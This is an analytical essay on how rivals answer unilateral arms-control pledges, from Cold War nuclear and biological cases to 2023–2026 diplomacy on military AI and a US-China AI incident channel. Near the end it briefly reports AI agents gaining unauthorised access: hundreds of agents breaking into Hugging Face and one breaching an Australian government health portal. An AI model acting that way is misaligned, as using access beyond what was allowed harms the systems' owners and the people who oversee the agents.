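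Some Soviet specialists seem never to have believed the American promise to give up biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later recalled that he and his colleagues thought the renunciation was a cover story. His account may be self-serving, since it makes the Soviet programme look defensive. If it is accurate, the United States made a sincere promise and destroyed its weapons, but did not convince the people best placed to understand what it had given up.

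The convention provided no inspectors, and the equipment used to grow dangerous bacteria is much the same as that used to make vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak from the laboratory, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat. A senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the biological weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged it in 1992, more than 22 years after Nixon's announcement.

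### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield. He also took American long-range bombers off their long-standing alert, according to EBSCO's *Bush Announces Nuclear Arms Reductions*. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls the measures "unilateral-reciprocal", meaning that the United States would act regardless but challenged the Soviet Union to take comparable steps.

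Koch reports that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest reduction the country had ever made in so short a time. The United States lost less military strength than one might expect from cuts of that size, because the Eastern bloc had broken up and many battlefield weapons no longer had an obvious use. Bush also had a self-interested reason to want a Soviet response. According to the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, he worried that the Kremlin might lose control of its arsenal as the Soviet Union broke up, so every Soviet weapon returned to central storage or destroyed made the United States safer.

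Bush called Gorbachev before the speech. Koch describes Gorbachev's first reaction as somewhat cautious but positive, and Gorbachev agreed that Bush could publicly express optimism about the Soviet reply. Gorbachev announced matching cuts on 5 October, eight days after the speech. Bush announced further reductions on 28 January 1992, and Yeltsin, by then governing an independent Russia, responded the next day.

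Soviet officials had only eight days to plan the withdrawal of thousands of weapons, but they already had some proposals to draw on. The National Security Archive's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) presents declassified documents showing that Bush had taken up ideas Gorbachev had put forward years before, so in a sense Bush was responding to Gorbachev. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, add that the Soviet Union needed the savings more than the United States did, and that Gorbachev hoped to raise his standing with Bush while his position at home was in danger.

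Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes the pledges as politically rather than legally binding, and as impossible to verify. Gorbachev had proposed talks on a binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons, but Sokov and Potter report that Washington was not prepared to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved. Moscow matched the American declaration and made large reductions, but it is less certain that Russia completed all the cuts it announced, and American officials have since questioned whether it did.

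### The American pledge on satellite tests, 2022

In April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly up from Earth and hit a satellite. Such tests scatter debris that can damage other countries' satellites. Russia had carried one out five months earlier.

The United States gave up little by making the pledge. It had already shown that it could destroy a satellite this way, and it remained free to keep the missiles, improve them and fire them without hitting anything. It also operates many satellites, so it benefits if other states stop destroying them in tests. Most of the states that joined gave up even less. Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Antisatellite Missile Tests* identifies only four countries that have demonstrated the capability: the United States, Russia, China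 and India. Of these four, only the United States was among the pledge's 37 participants by October 2023.

Russia and China called for broader restrictions, objecting that the American text covered tests but not the weapons themselves. Their joint draft treaty against weapons in space competes with the American pledge, but they presented it in 2008, 14 years before the pledge, so it cannot have begun as a counter-statement.

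The disagreement came to a vote on 7 December 2022, less than eight months after Harris spoke. The resolution asked all states to stop destructive tests and to "contribute to legally binding instruments" against an arms race in space, as quoted by Via Satellite (2022). The UN General Assembly's record, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), shows 155 votes in favour, 9 against and 9 abstentions, with 20 members not voting. Russia and China voted against and India abstained, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*. The Arms Control Association's *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban* notes that the resolution is not legally binding. Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022) lists only nine countries, all friendly to the United States, that had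 followed it with their own pledges by the time of the vote: Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France.

In April 2024, Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft resolution in the UN Security Council on preventing an arms race in space, while China abstained, according to UN Geneva's *General Assembly debates Russia’s veto of space arms race resolution* (2024).

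Neither China nor Russia had repeated its destructive test by the end of 2024. This is very weak evidence about the pledge's effect, because China's only such test was in 2007 and Russia's was in 2021, so several years without one are normal. A breach of the pledge would at least be obvious, because several countries track objects in orbit and would notice a satellite breaking into hundreds of pieces.

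### Why Moscow matched in 1991 and cheated after 1969

| First declaration | What the rival did | What the rival wanted anyway | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet halt to nuclear tests, 1958 | Offered to match after 144 days, and stopped after seven months | Credit for seeking peace, and a look inside the Soviet Union | Most explosions, but little of the preparation |
| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Signed a treaty after 28 months, and secretly broke it | A biological arsenal | Almost nothing |
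| American nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Announced its own cuts after eight days | Savings, and better relations with Washington | Too little to confirm how many warheads were gone |
| American pledge on satellite tests, 2022 | Voted against it after almost eight months | A broader treaty, with no limit on tests until then | Any destructive test |

Soviet leaders' own aims explain their conduct better than other states' ability to check their promises. Gorbachev wanted fewer nuclear weapons, while the Soviet leaders of the 1970s wanted biological ones. In 1991, Bush gave Gorbachev a reason to act quickly and political cover for cuts he had favoured for years. Both governments made deep cuts, though neither could confirm what the other had destroyed. Nixon had offered Moscow no comparable benefit for giving up its biological weapons programme, and by disarming first he removed a competitor.

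Visibility seems to matter more for how a rival refuses. Russia and China could not have joined the satellite pledge and secretly broken it, so they voted no. The Soviet Union also resumed testing openly in 1961, partly because it wanted the explosions to be frightening. With biological weapons, Moscow could sign the treaty, take credit for signing and secretly continue its program. If this is right, a rival's agreement is least informative where cheating is easiest, because a government that doesn't intend to comply will agree too.

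The declarations also differed in how much the first state stood to lose. Nixon could risk being deceived because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and Bush could because the Soviet Union was collapsing. This fits Jervis's argument that a state can take more risks when a single deception won't ruin it, but it also means neither case shows how a government behaves when it gives up something vital.

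### How far the comparison goes

These four well-known cases were chosen because they are instructive. They are not a representative sample, so two matches in four cases do not mean that rivals match half the time. A fair count would include unilateral declarations that nobody answered, most of which have been forgotten. Three of the cases also involve the same two countries, and China responds in only one of the four.

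It is also hard to say what would have happened without the declarations. Gorbachev might have cut his arsenal anyway, perhaps more slowly. The results depend on when one looks. In April 1958 the United States criticized the Soviet test halt, by November it had stopped testing too, and by the end of 1961 both sides were testing again. The Soviet response to Nixon looked like a success for years.

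AI training is harder to observe than a nuclear or anti-satellite missile test. A nuclear explosion in the air releases radioactive material that other countries can sample, and a shattered satellite leaves fragments that they can track, but training a model leaves no comparable trace outside the building. Outsiders can find a very large data centre, but the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers, just as the same fermenters can produce a vaccine or a weapon. A state could also halt its largest training runs while its researchers kept improving their methods, much as American weapons laboratories kept working through the nuclear test moratorium. Without some way of checking what the chips are doing, a rival's promise to match a pause in training would be closer to the Soviet Union's 1972 signature of the Biological Weapons Convention, which it secretly violated,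 than to the test moratorium.

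## How have China, Russia and the United States answered declarations on military AI?

On 16 February 2023, ten months after its pledge on satellite tests, the United States proposed standards for AI in warfare in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It invited other governments to endorse the declaration. *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites armies' use of robotic vehicles, drones and unmanned boats in Ukraine and elsewhere as one reason regulation had become more urgent. China had published its own position on military AI 14 months before the US declaration. Russia has mostly opposed new rules, whoever proposed them.

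### Two texts, and who would bear the burden of each

The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* explains that governments endorsing the Declaration accept that military AI must comply with international law and be used within a responsible human chain of command. The Declaration also lists ten measures. According to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI policies, governments should oversee and rigorously test their military AI, give each system clear functions, train staff, reduce unintended bias and build in safeguards (*Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, 2023). None of these commitments bans a weapon or lets one state inspect another's systems. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the Declaration is neither a binding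 treaty nor a detailed framework, but describes it as a promising blueprint for a growing consensus.

By November 2023, 45 countries had joined the US-led declaration on responsible military use of AI, including Britain, Japan and South Korea but not China (Wang, *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, 2023). The number had reached 54 by March 2024, when the State Department hosted the endorsers' first plenary meeting and they planned three working groups (Akin, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024).

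It is less clear whether Washington still promotes the Declaration. The United States' *Explanation of vote*, submitted to a UN committee in late 2025, cited the US military's policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles for AI as evidence that the country sets the "gold standard", but did not mention the Declaration. It welcomed talks with other countries outside the UN, so the United States had not ruled out returning to the Declaration.

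In December 2021, China submitted its *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Under this treaty, governments have spent more than a decade in Geneva discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. The paper covers many of the same topics as the American text and some that the American text leaves out.

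| Subject | American Declaration, 2023 | Chinese paper, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| International law | Military AI must comply with it, in particular with the humanitarian law that governs conduct in war | New weapons must comply with it, and states should try to reduce collateral casualties |
| Human role | Use within a responsible human chain of command and control | Humans bear final responsibility, control "relevant weapon systems" and can suspend them at any time |
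| Reliability | Rigorous testing, clear functions, training and safeguards | Better security and reliability, risk assessment and training |
| Military advantage | No limit | No pursuit of "absolute military advantage", and no use of AI to start a war or seek hegemony |
| Research | No limit | "Self-restraint" in research and development, and no premature use of dangerous technologies |
| Who makes the rules | The governments that choose to endorse the text | All states, through a "universal international regime" |
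| Trade in technology | Nothing | Removal of "man-made barriers" in science and technology |

China and the United States agree that armies should test their weapons, train operators and keep weapons under command. Armies already have reason to do this, because a system that fails or attacks the wrong target is of little use. The two governments differ over anything that one of them would have to give up. A rule against seeking absolute military advantage would mainly restrain the stronger side, which in 2021 was the United States. China probably aimed the clause on barriers at American limits on technology sales.

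The American measures suited the United States just as well. The Pentagon had issued its policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and its ethical principles for AI in 2020, so the Declaration largely asked other countries to do what the United States already said it did. China could probably have accepted most of the ten measures without changing its plans, but endorsing them would have meant accepting that the United States could write the rules and get China's endorsement afterwards.

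China's position on human control appears stricter than the American one, but how strict it is depends heavily on the word "relevant". The paper doesn't specify which weapon systems are relevant, and Chinese officials still use the word without defining it. *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, describes this as "strategic ambiguity". On this reading, Beijing wants legitimacy for its own autonomous weapons and limits on the more advanced American ones.

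Neither text is clearly a response to the other, since China's came first and the American one grew out of policies that predate both. China's immediate response to the Declaration was near silence. On 30 November 2023, about two weeks after the State Department announced the 45 endorsements, a journalist asked the Chinese defence ministry about reports that China and the United States might agree to limit military AI. The spokesman, Wu Qian, pointed to an AI initiative that Xi had announced the month before and to China's own papers at the UN. He offered to seek consensus with all parties but didn't mention the Declaration.

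The analysts in Wang's article thought China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its military options. Geopolitechs describes suspicion on both sides. Many people in China believed that Washington talked about arms control while doing everything it could to put AI into its forces. They also doubted it would stay in a treaty, since Trump had withdrawn the United States from the INF Treaty, which banned certain nuclear-capable missiles. Some on the American side felt that China had no interest in controlling AI weapons. The Chinese complaint about the INF Treaty is an example of the problem Jervis identified, that leaders can't bind their successors.

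### Three summits on military AI

The next table shows what each government did on six occasions between 2023 and 2026. The first, second and fifth were part of the summit series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started.

| Occasion | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague summit, February 2023: "call to action" | Joined | Did not join | Joined |
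| Seoul summit, September 2024: "Blueprint for Action" | Refused | Received no invitation | Joined |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Voted no | Voted no |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Abstained | Voted no | Voted no |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026: 20 principles | Refused | Did not sign | Refused |
| UN exchanges on military AI, Geneva, June 2026 | Made proposals | Opposed any binding measure | Did not attend |

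China and the United States both supported the 2023 call to action, which was brief and general. The Seoul blueprint went further and demanded human control over "all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment", as quoted in a report by the news agency AFP that Fortune published as *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). China sent a delegation but did not sign. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

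Chinese officials gave no direct reason for the refusal. In Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), a Foreign Ministry spokesperson lists principles the delegation presented, such as prudence, a "people-centered approach" and multilateralism, and the newspaper says foreign media "hyped" the refusal. The nuclear sentence may have been part of the problem, since it covered more than the decision to launch. But Xi and President Biden agreed two months later that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so Beijing can't have objected to the basic idea. The forum or the drafting seems a likelier obstacle.

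At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, compared with about 60 for the earlier documents, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The new text was more detailed but not binding. Its signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. They also agreed to share information about national oversight, though only "where consistent with national security". Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were still uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

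That would suggest that governments drop out as declarations become more specific, but several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. The fall in numbers probably has more than one cause.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the choice as a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not. He said that Russia and China were moving very fast, and that this made it urgent both to develop military AI and to use it responsibly.

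China's delegate in A Coruña, Li Chijiang, repeated much of the 2021 paper. According to the official account in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China also promised to "advance military intelligentization", which means building AI into its armed forces, while avoiding an arms race and keeping its policy transparent. This promise at least covered China's own conduct as well as advising others. But any government can call its own programme modernisation and its rival's an arms race, so China could make the promise whatever it intended to do.

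Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, an official Communist Party newspaper, said more about why each government stayed out. In Jin's account, the United States wanted to protect its lead and its freedom to deploy new systems, and preferred to write rules with allies. China objected that "responsible use" was vague and that the text did nothing to offset the advantages of countries that had started early. China was also catching up quickly and needed room to develop and deploy its own systems. Both governments doubted that anyone could verify compliance and saw little value in principles without practical force.

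Some of these reasons are hard to reconcile. If the principles were too vague to bind anybody, they could hardly have stopped China from catching up. The objections make more sense if Beijing was worried about what might follow, such as firmer rules built on principles other governments had drafted. American diplomats had given a similar reason for opposing a UN resolution three months earlier.

### Votes at the United Nations

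The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, according to the UN disarmament office's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The United States voted for it. The following year's resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voting against, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

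In practice, the 2025 resolution did little more than arrange a three-day discussion in Geneva. But the United States warned in its explanation that the resolution risked leading to a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology and over American soldiers, and wrote that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

The resolution went slightly further than its predecessor, which only asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views, but the US position changed more than the text did. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the US vote with President Trump's call for victory in a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence". The United States also changed its vote on autonomous weapons between 2024 and 2025. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence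 and international peace and security*, think the new administration is part of the likely explanation, along with geopolitical tension and objections to the text. The American election probably explains why the United States stopped supporting such resolutions better than anything China did.

China says that rules for military AI should come from the UN, but its votes there only partly fit that position. It abstained on the resolution on autonomous weapons, which passed by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions and asked CCW members to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". It had been more accommodating on the resolution about military AI in general, which led only to a discussion.

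China, Russia and the United States took the same side in the Geneva talks in 2025. Bruun and colleagues report that all three, along with Israel, insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons under discussion. Most governments wanted to delete it, and some warned that the word could exempt weapons that injure people or damage property. Several governments, including the United States and Israel, initially supported a compromise that would have kept the word but made clear that non-lethal weapons were not excluded.

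Russia has been the most consistent opponent. It voted against both resolutions in 2025, and *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that its representative at the Geneva exchanges in June 2026 was "adamantly opposed" to binding measures. Because Russia rejected binding rules regardless of who proposed them, its votes are weak evidence of how it would answer a particular declaration.

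Russia also needs a counter-statement less than China does, because CCW members decide by consensus and one country can block an agreement. Before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure forced organisers to cancel several of the conference's formal meetings. The members eventually agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. About 100 countries had supported regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

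Campaigners mostly blame Russia, but *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Newsday, notes that the United States also wants fewer restrictions on developing such weapons. When one power is willing to obstruct a text publicly, other powers that dislike it can avoid opposing it openly.

Russia was willing to propose UN principles for AI on condition that they did not apply to the military. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee adopted a Russian draft by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The draft promotes access to AI for developing countries and warns against monopolies, but Russia expressly excluded military use from it, as CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports.

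### China's criticism of American military AI in 2026

On 11 March 2026 the Chinese defence ministry criticised the American military's use of AI. Its spokesman, Jiang Bin, was answering a journalist's question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded that American technology companies let the military use their AI without restriction. The journalist had also asked about reports that American forces used AI extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran.

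Jiang warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and against letting AI have too much influence over decisions about war. He said such choices weakened accountability and could let technology run out of control, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He also repeated the 2021 paper's demands that humans control all relevant weapons and that no country use AI to pursue absolute military dominance.

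Jiang's criticism was unusually specific because it addressed reported American conduct. But he was reacting to a lack of American restraint, so his statement can't show how China would answer an American promise. He made no new promise about China's own forces and threatened no countermeasure. China had an interest in making the statement whatever its own army was doing, since the American operations gave it a chance to look responsible to other governments.

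Three months later China took its proposals to the UN exchanges in Geneva. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, asked other governments to act prudently, uphold humanitarian principles, keep relevant weapons under human control at all times and build a framework with universal participation, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). The United States did not respond to these proposals because it had not sent anyone to the meeting. It had voted against holding the exchanges, so its absence was probably aimed at the UN more than at China.

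Shen also called the use of AI in warfare an irreversible trend. China's language had already been moving in this direction. In a 2021 paper, China asked countries to restrain their research and development and said that humans must be able to suspend weapons at any time. Neither point appears in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a UN submission that the ministry presents as a continuation of the 2021 paper. The submission still calls for human control and opposes seeking absolute advantage. It also proposes a testing system based on levels of risk and says that measures against risk should not hinder innovation.

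Leaving out the request for restraint in research fits Jin's explanation that China wanted room to catch up, because that request was one of the few that could have slowed China's own programme. The omission is not strong evidence, though, since the 2021 paper also assumed that countries would go on developing advanced weapons, and a shorter document has to leave things out.

### Procurement, doctrine and deployment

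No public evidence shows that China, Russia or the United States cancelled a weapon, rewrote its doctrine or held back a system because of a rival's statement on military AI. The American policies closest to the Declaration predate it. Klare reports that American forces used the AI-based Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. China has openly committed to putting more AI into its armed forces.

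None of this necessarily breaks a promise. An army can use AI to find targets and still follow the Declaration if it tests the system, trains the operators and keeps commanders responsible. China can build AI into every branch of its forces and still deny that it is seeking an absolute advantage. A government that wanted to show its rival had broken a commitment would have trouble finding wording that the rival had clearly violated.

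Officials' statements about their own programmes suggest that they pay more attention to rivals' weapons than to rivals' principles. In A Coruña, China gave "global trends in military transformation" as one reason for adopting more military AI, and Brekelmans cited the speed of Russia and China as a reason for European countries to develop their own. These remarks link rivals' conduct to decisions about developing or adopting military AI, and no comparable remark links such a decision to a rival's declaration. The remarks don't prove that any government bought a particular system in response to a rival, since officials often mention foreign threats to justify what they already want.

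Secrecy limits how much anyone can conclude from this. A ministry could have added a test, delayed a drone or narrowed a system's permitted targets without telling the public, and an outsider inspecting the drone might not notice that its software had changed. But none of the three governments has claimed to have given up a weapon in response to a rival's appeal. A government that had done so would usually want the credit, as Gorbachev did in 1991, and would want the rival to know that it should reciprocate.

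## When has a one-sided pledge become a joint one?

China has joined the United States in one pledge on military AI, the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made this promise in 2022, and Biden and Xi affirmed a shorter version of it in November 2024. Two years later an American official said Trump and Xi had agreed to a broader pledge covering all major military operations, but neither government put it in writing after their meeting.

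### The nuclear pledge

The three Western nuclear powers promised in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review repeated the promise that October. In early May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, called on China and Russia to make a similar commitment.

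American and Chinese officials met in Geneva less than two weeks later, on 14 May, for the first session of an AI dialogue that Biden and Xi had agreed to hold. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) reports that they discussed AI's risks and global governance. When the two presidents met in Lima that November, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and said they would develop military uses of AI prudently and responsibly.

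The Lima statement rules out letting a machine decide by itself to use a nuclear weapon. The Western pledge was broader because it also covered the steps before and after that decision. Under the Lima wording, AI could analyze satellite images, report that an attack had begun, rank the possible responses and transmit the order to the missile crews, as long as a person gave the order. A president with only a few minutes to decide might have little information beyond the software's output.

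An incident with conventional forces shows why those earlier steps matter even when humans control the decision throughout. In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces on patrol had prepared to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report wrongly described it as carrying nuclear material. According to CCTV News's retelling, an officer rechecked the intelligence report just before the operation and found that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

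China gave up very little in Lima. The Communist Party insists on commanding the army, so it has no obvious wish to let software start a nuclear war, and China's 2021 paper on military AI had already called for human control of "relevant weapon systems". China has always refused three-way talks on nuclear cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Lima statement set no limit on China's arsenal, and a promise about who gives the order is no greater a concession for a small nuclear power than for a large one.

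Neither side could check the other's compliance either, because nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. A government that planned to automate everything except the final order could sign as readily as a cautious one. A rival would therefore learn nothing from the signature, and Brack's estimate of the probability that Arden is sincere would stay at 0.4.

The statement may still be believable, because neither government wants a computer error to start a nuclear war, and their interests are rarely closer than they are here. It also gives officials in both countries a sentence to cite if someone proposes to automate more of the system. China was still citing it in October 2026, when its state broadcaster repeated the Lima wording more than 20 months after Biden left office.

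### Did the American pledge cause the joint one?

China may not have been following the American lead when it matched the Western powers' 2022 pledge in the Lima statement, even though Washington had asked it to do so six months earlier. The statement wasn't presented as a reply to the pledge, and CCTV News starts its history of the AI talks with the two presidents' 2023 summit, leaving the pledge out. China also held a similar view before 2022, so the American pledge can't have given it the idea.

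The timing fits another explanation equally well. Lima was the last meeting between Biden and Xi before Biden left office, so both leaders had reason to want something to announce, and a sentence that both sides already agreed with was easy to produce.

China refused to sign the Seoul blueprint, but two months later in Lima it accepted narrower wording in a statement it had negotiated as one of two equals. Either the narrower wording or the equal role could explain why it agreed the second time, and both suggest that Beijing cared a good deal about how it joined.

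Russia is a useful comparison because Dean appealed to both countries. Russia did not join the Western pledge or the Lima statement. It was fighting in Ukraine and had no summit with Biden at which to announce anything, so the American pledge alone was apparently not enough to get a rival to join. However, China and Russia differ in many other ways, and two countries are a very small sample.

Most likely, much of the wording came from the American pledge, which also let American diplomats ask for something their own government had already promised. There is no public sign that the pledge changed how China commands its nuclear forces. Lima looks a little like Gorbachev's cuts in 1991, when the Soviet Union used an American announcement as an occasion to do what it already favoured, except that Gorbachev withdrew weapons.

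The principle has met opposition in larger groups of states. In 2025, the United States and Russia voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command. The American vote fits Washington's objections that year to any UN control over AI, so it doesn't show that the United States had dropped its own pledge.

China, Russia and the United States could easily have adopted the principle together in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The last of the four points in their *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published in full by Xinhua, reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and they did not mention AI or human control. The Korea Times reports that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, so it is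 hard to see what he would have lost by adding a sentence on human control. The omission doesn't show which of the three governments, if any, objected to one.

### From trade talks to an incident channel

The AI dialogue that began in Geneva resumed under Trump. He and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI during his visit to Beijing in May 2026. The first took place in September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The newspaper calls it the first AI dialogue "under" the trade consultations, which is consistent with the Geneva meeting having taken place two years earlier.

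Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead American official on relations with China, set up the new talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng. The arrangement is practical because the two men already meet regularly and can reach their presidents quickly. But neither runs an army or an AI laboratory, and if they discuss safety alongside tariffs and farm purchases, they could easily treat it as something to trade.

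Xi visited Washington later that month, and both governments then announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council used "AI". The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same two commitments. Unlike the later understanding on military operations, this agreement is plainly joint.

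Washington's announcement of an incident line with Beijing was probably an early report of something the two governments had largely settled, rather than a proposal that Beijing accepted within days. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials announced the plans before the two presidents met. But Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society told CCTV News that the governments had agreed in principle in May, and their officials had discussed AI again at the September trade talks.

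The agreement does not require either government to hold back anything it is building. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough at the summit, though analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

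In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described a wider agenda. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. Two days later, a China Daily editorial accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. The editorial still supported the talks, and argued that cooperation should come first and competition should have limits.

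### What would the channel need?

Rudd understood in early October that the channel was already running. On 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Both accounts could be right, since two governments can open a channel before they decide what to use it for.

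The usual comparison is with the hotline between Moscow and Washington, an encrypted telegraph link that opened in August 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. An AI incident is harder to recognise than a nuclear crisis, and the government concerned may not hear of it if it happens inside a company.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would therefore first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and employ technical staff to make that judgment. Triolo suggested that one government might alert the other if an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's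 models had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in this way, and another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health portal.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold. He thought the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command. That distinction may be hard to apply in the first hours of an incident, because a government that sees a foreign AI agent inside its networks cannot easily tell whether somebody sent it. An alert from the other side could settle the question, but only if the government believed it.

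An honest alert would be a more informative signal than most of the declarations described above, because sending it would be embarrassing. It would also reveal something to a rival about what the sender's most advanced systems can do. Triolo thought that the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protected such information. To avoid revealing it, a government might be tempted to report only incidents that the other side was about to discover anyway. An absence of alerts could therefore mean either that nothing has gone wrong or that nobody is admitting it.

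Chinese analysts have asked for some of the same things. Liu Chong directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. He set out his proposals just after the September summit. Choi's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* summarises them from a South China Morning Post report. Liu wanted the two countries to start with a shared vocabulary, agreeing on how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing risk should lead a developer to slow or stop training.

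Liu doubted that governments could draw fixed red lines while the technology was changing so quickly, and preferred a system that adjusted the response as the risk changed. He did not think governments needed to share core technology or their models' internal parameters. He thought risk management should continue even if the technology race became fiercer.

One of Liu's requests, that American companies take the lead in disclosing risks, would be much harder for Washington to accept. He argued that many of the most advanced American models are closed to outside inspection, and he may well be right that their developers know the most about the dangers. But disclosure would also help Chinese developers judge how far ahead the Americans were, so the burden would fall mostly on the United States.

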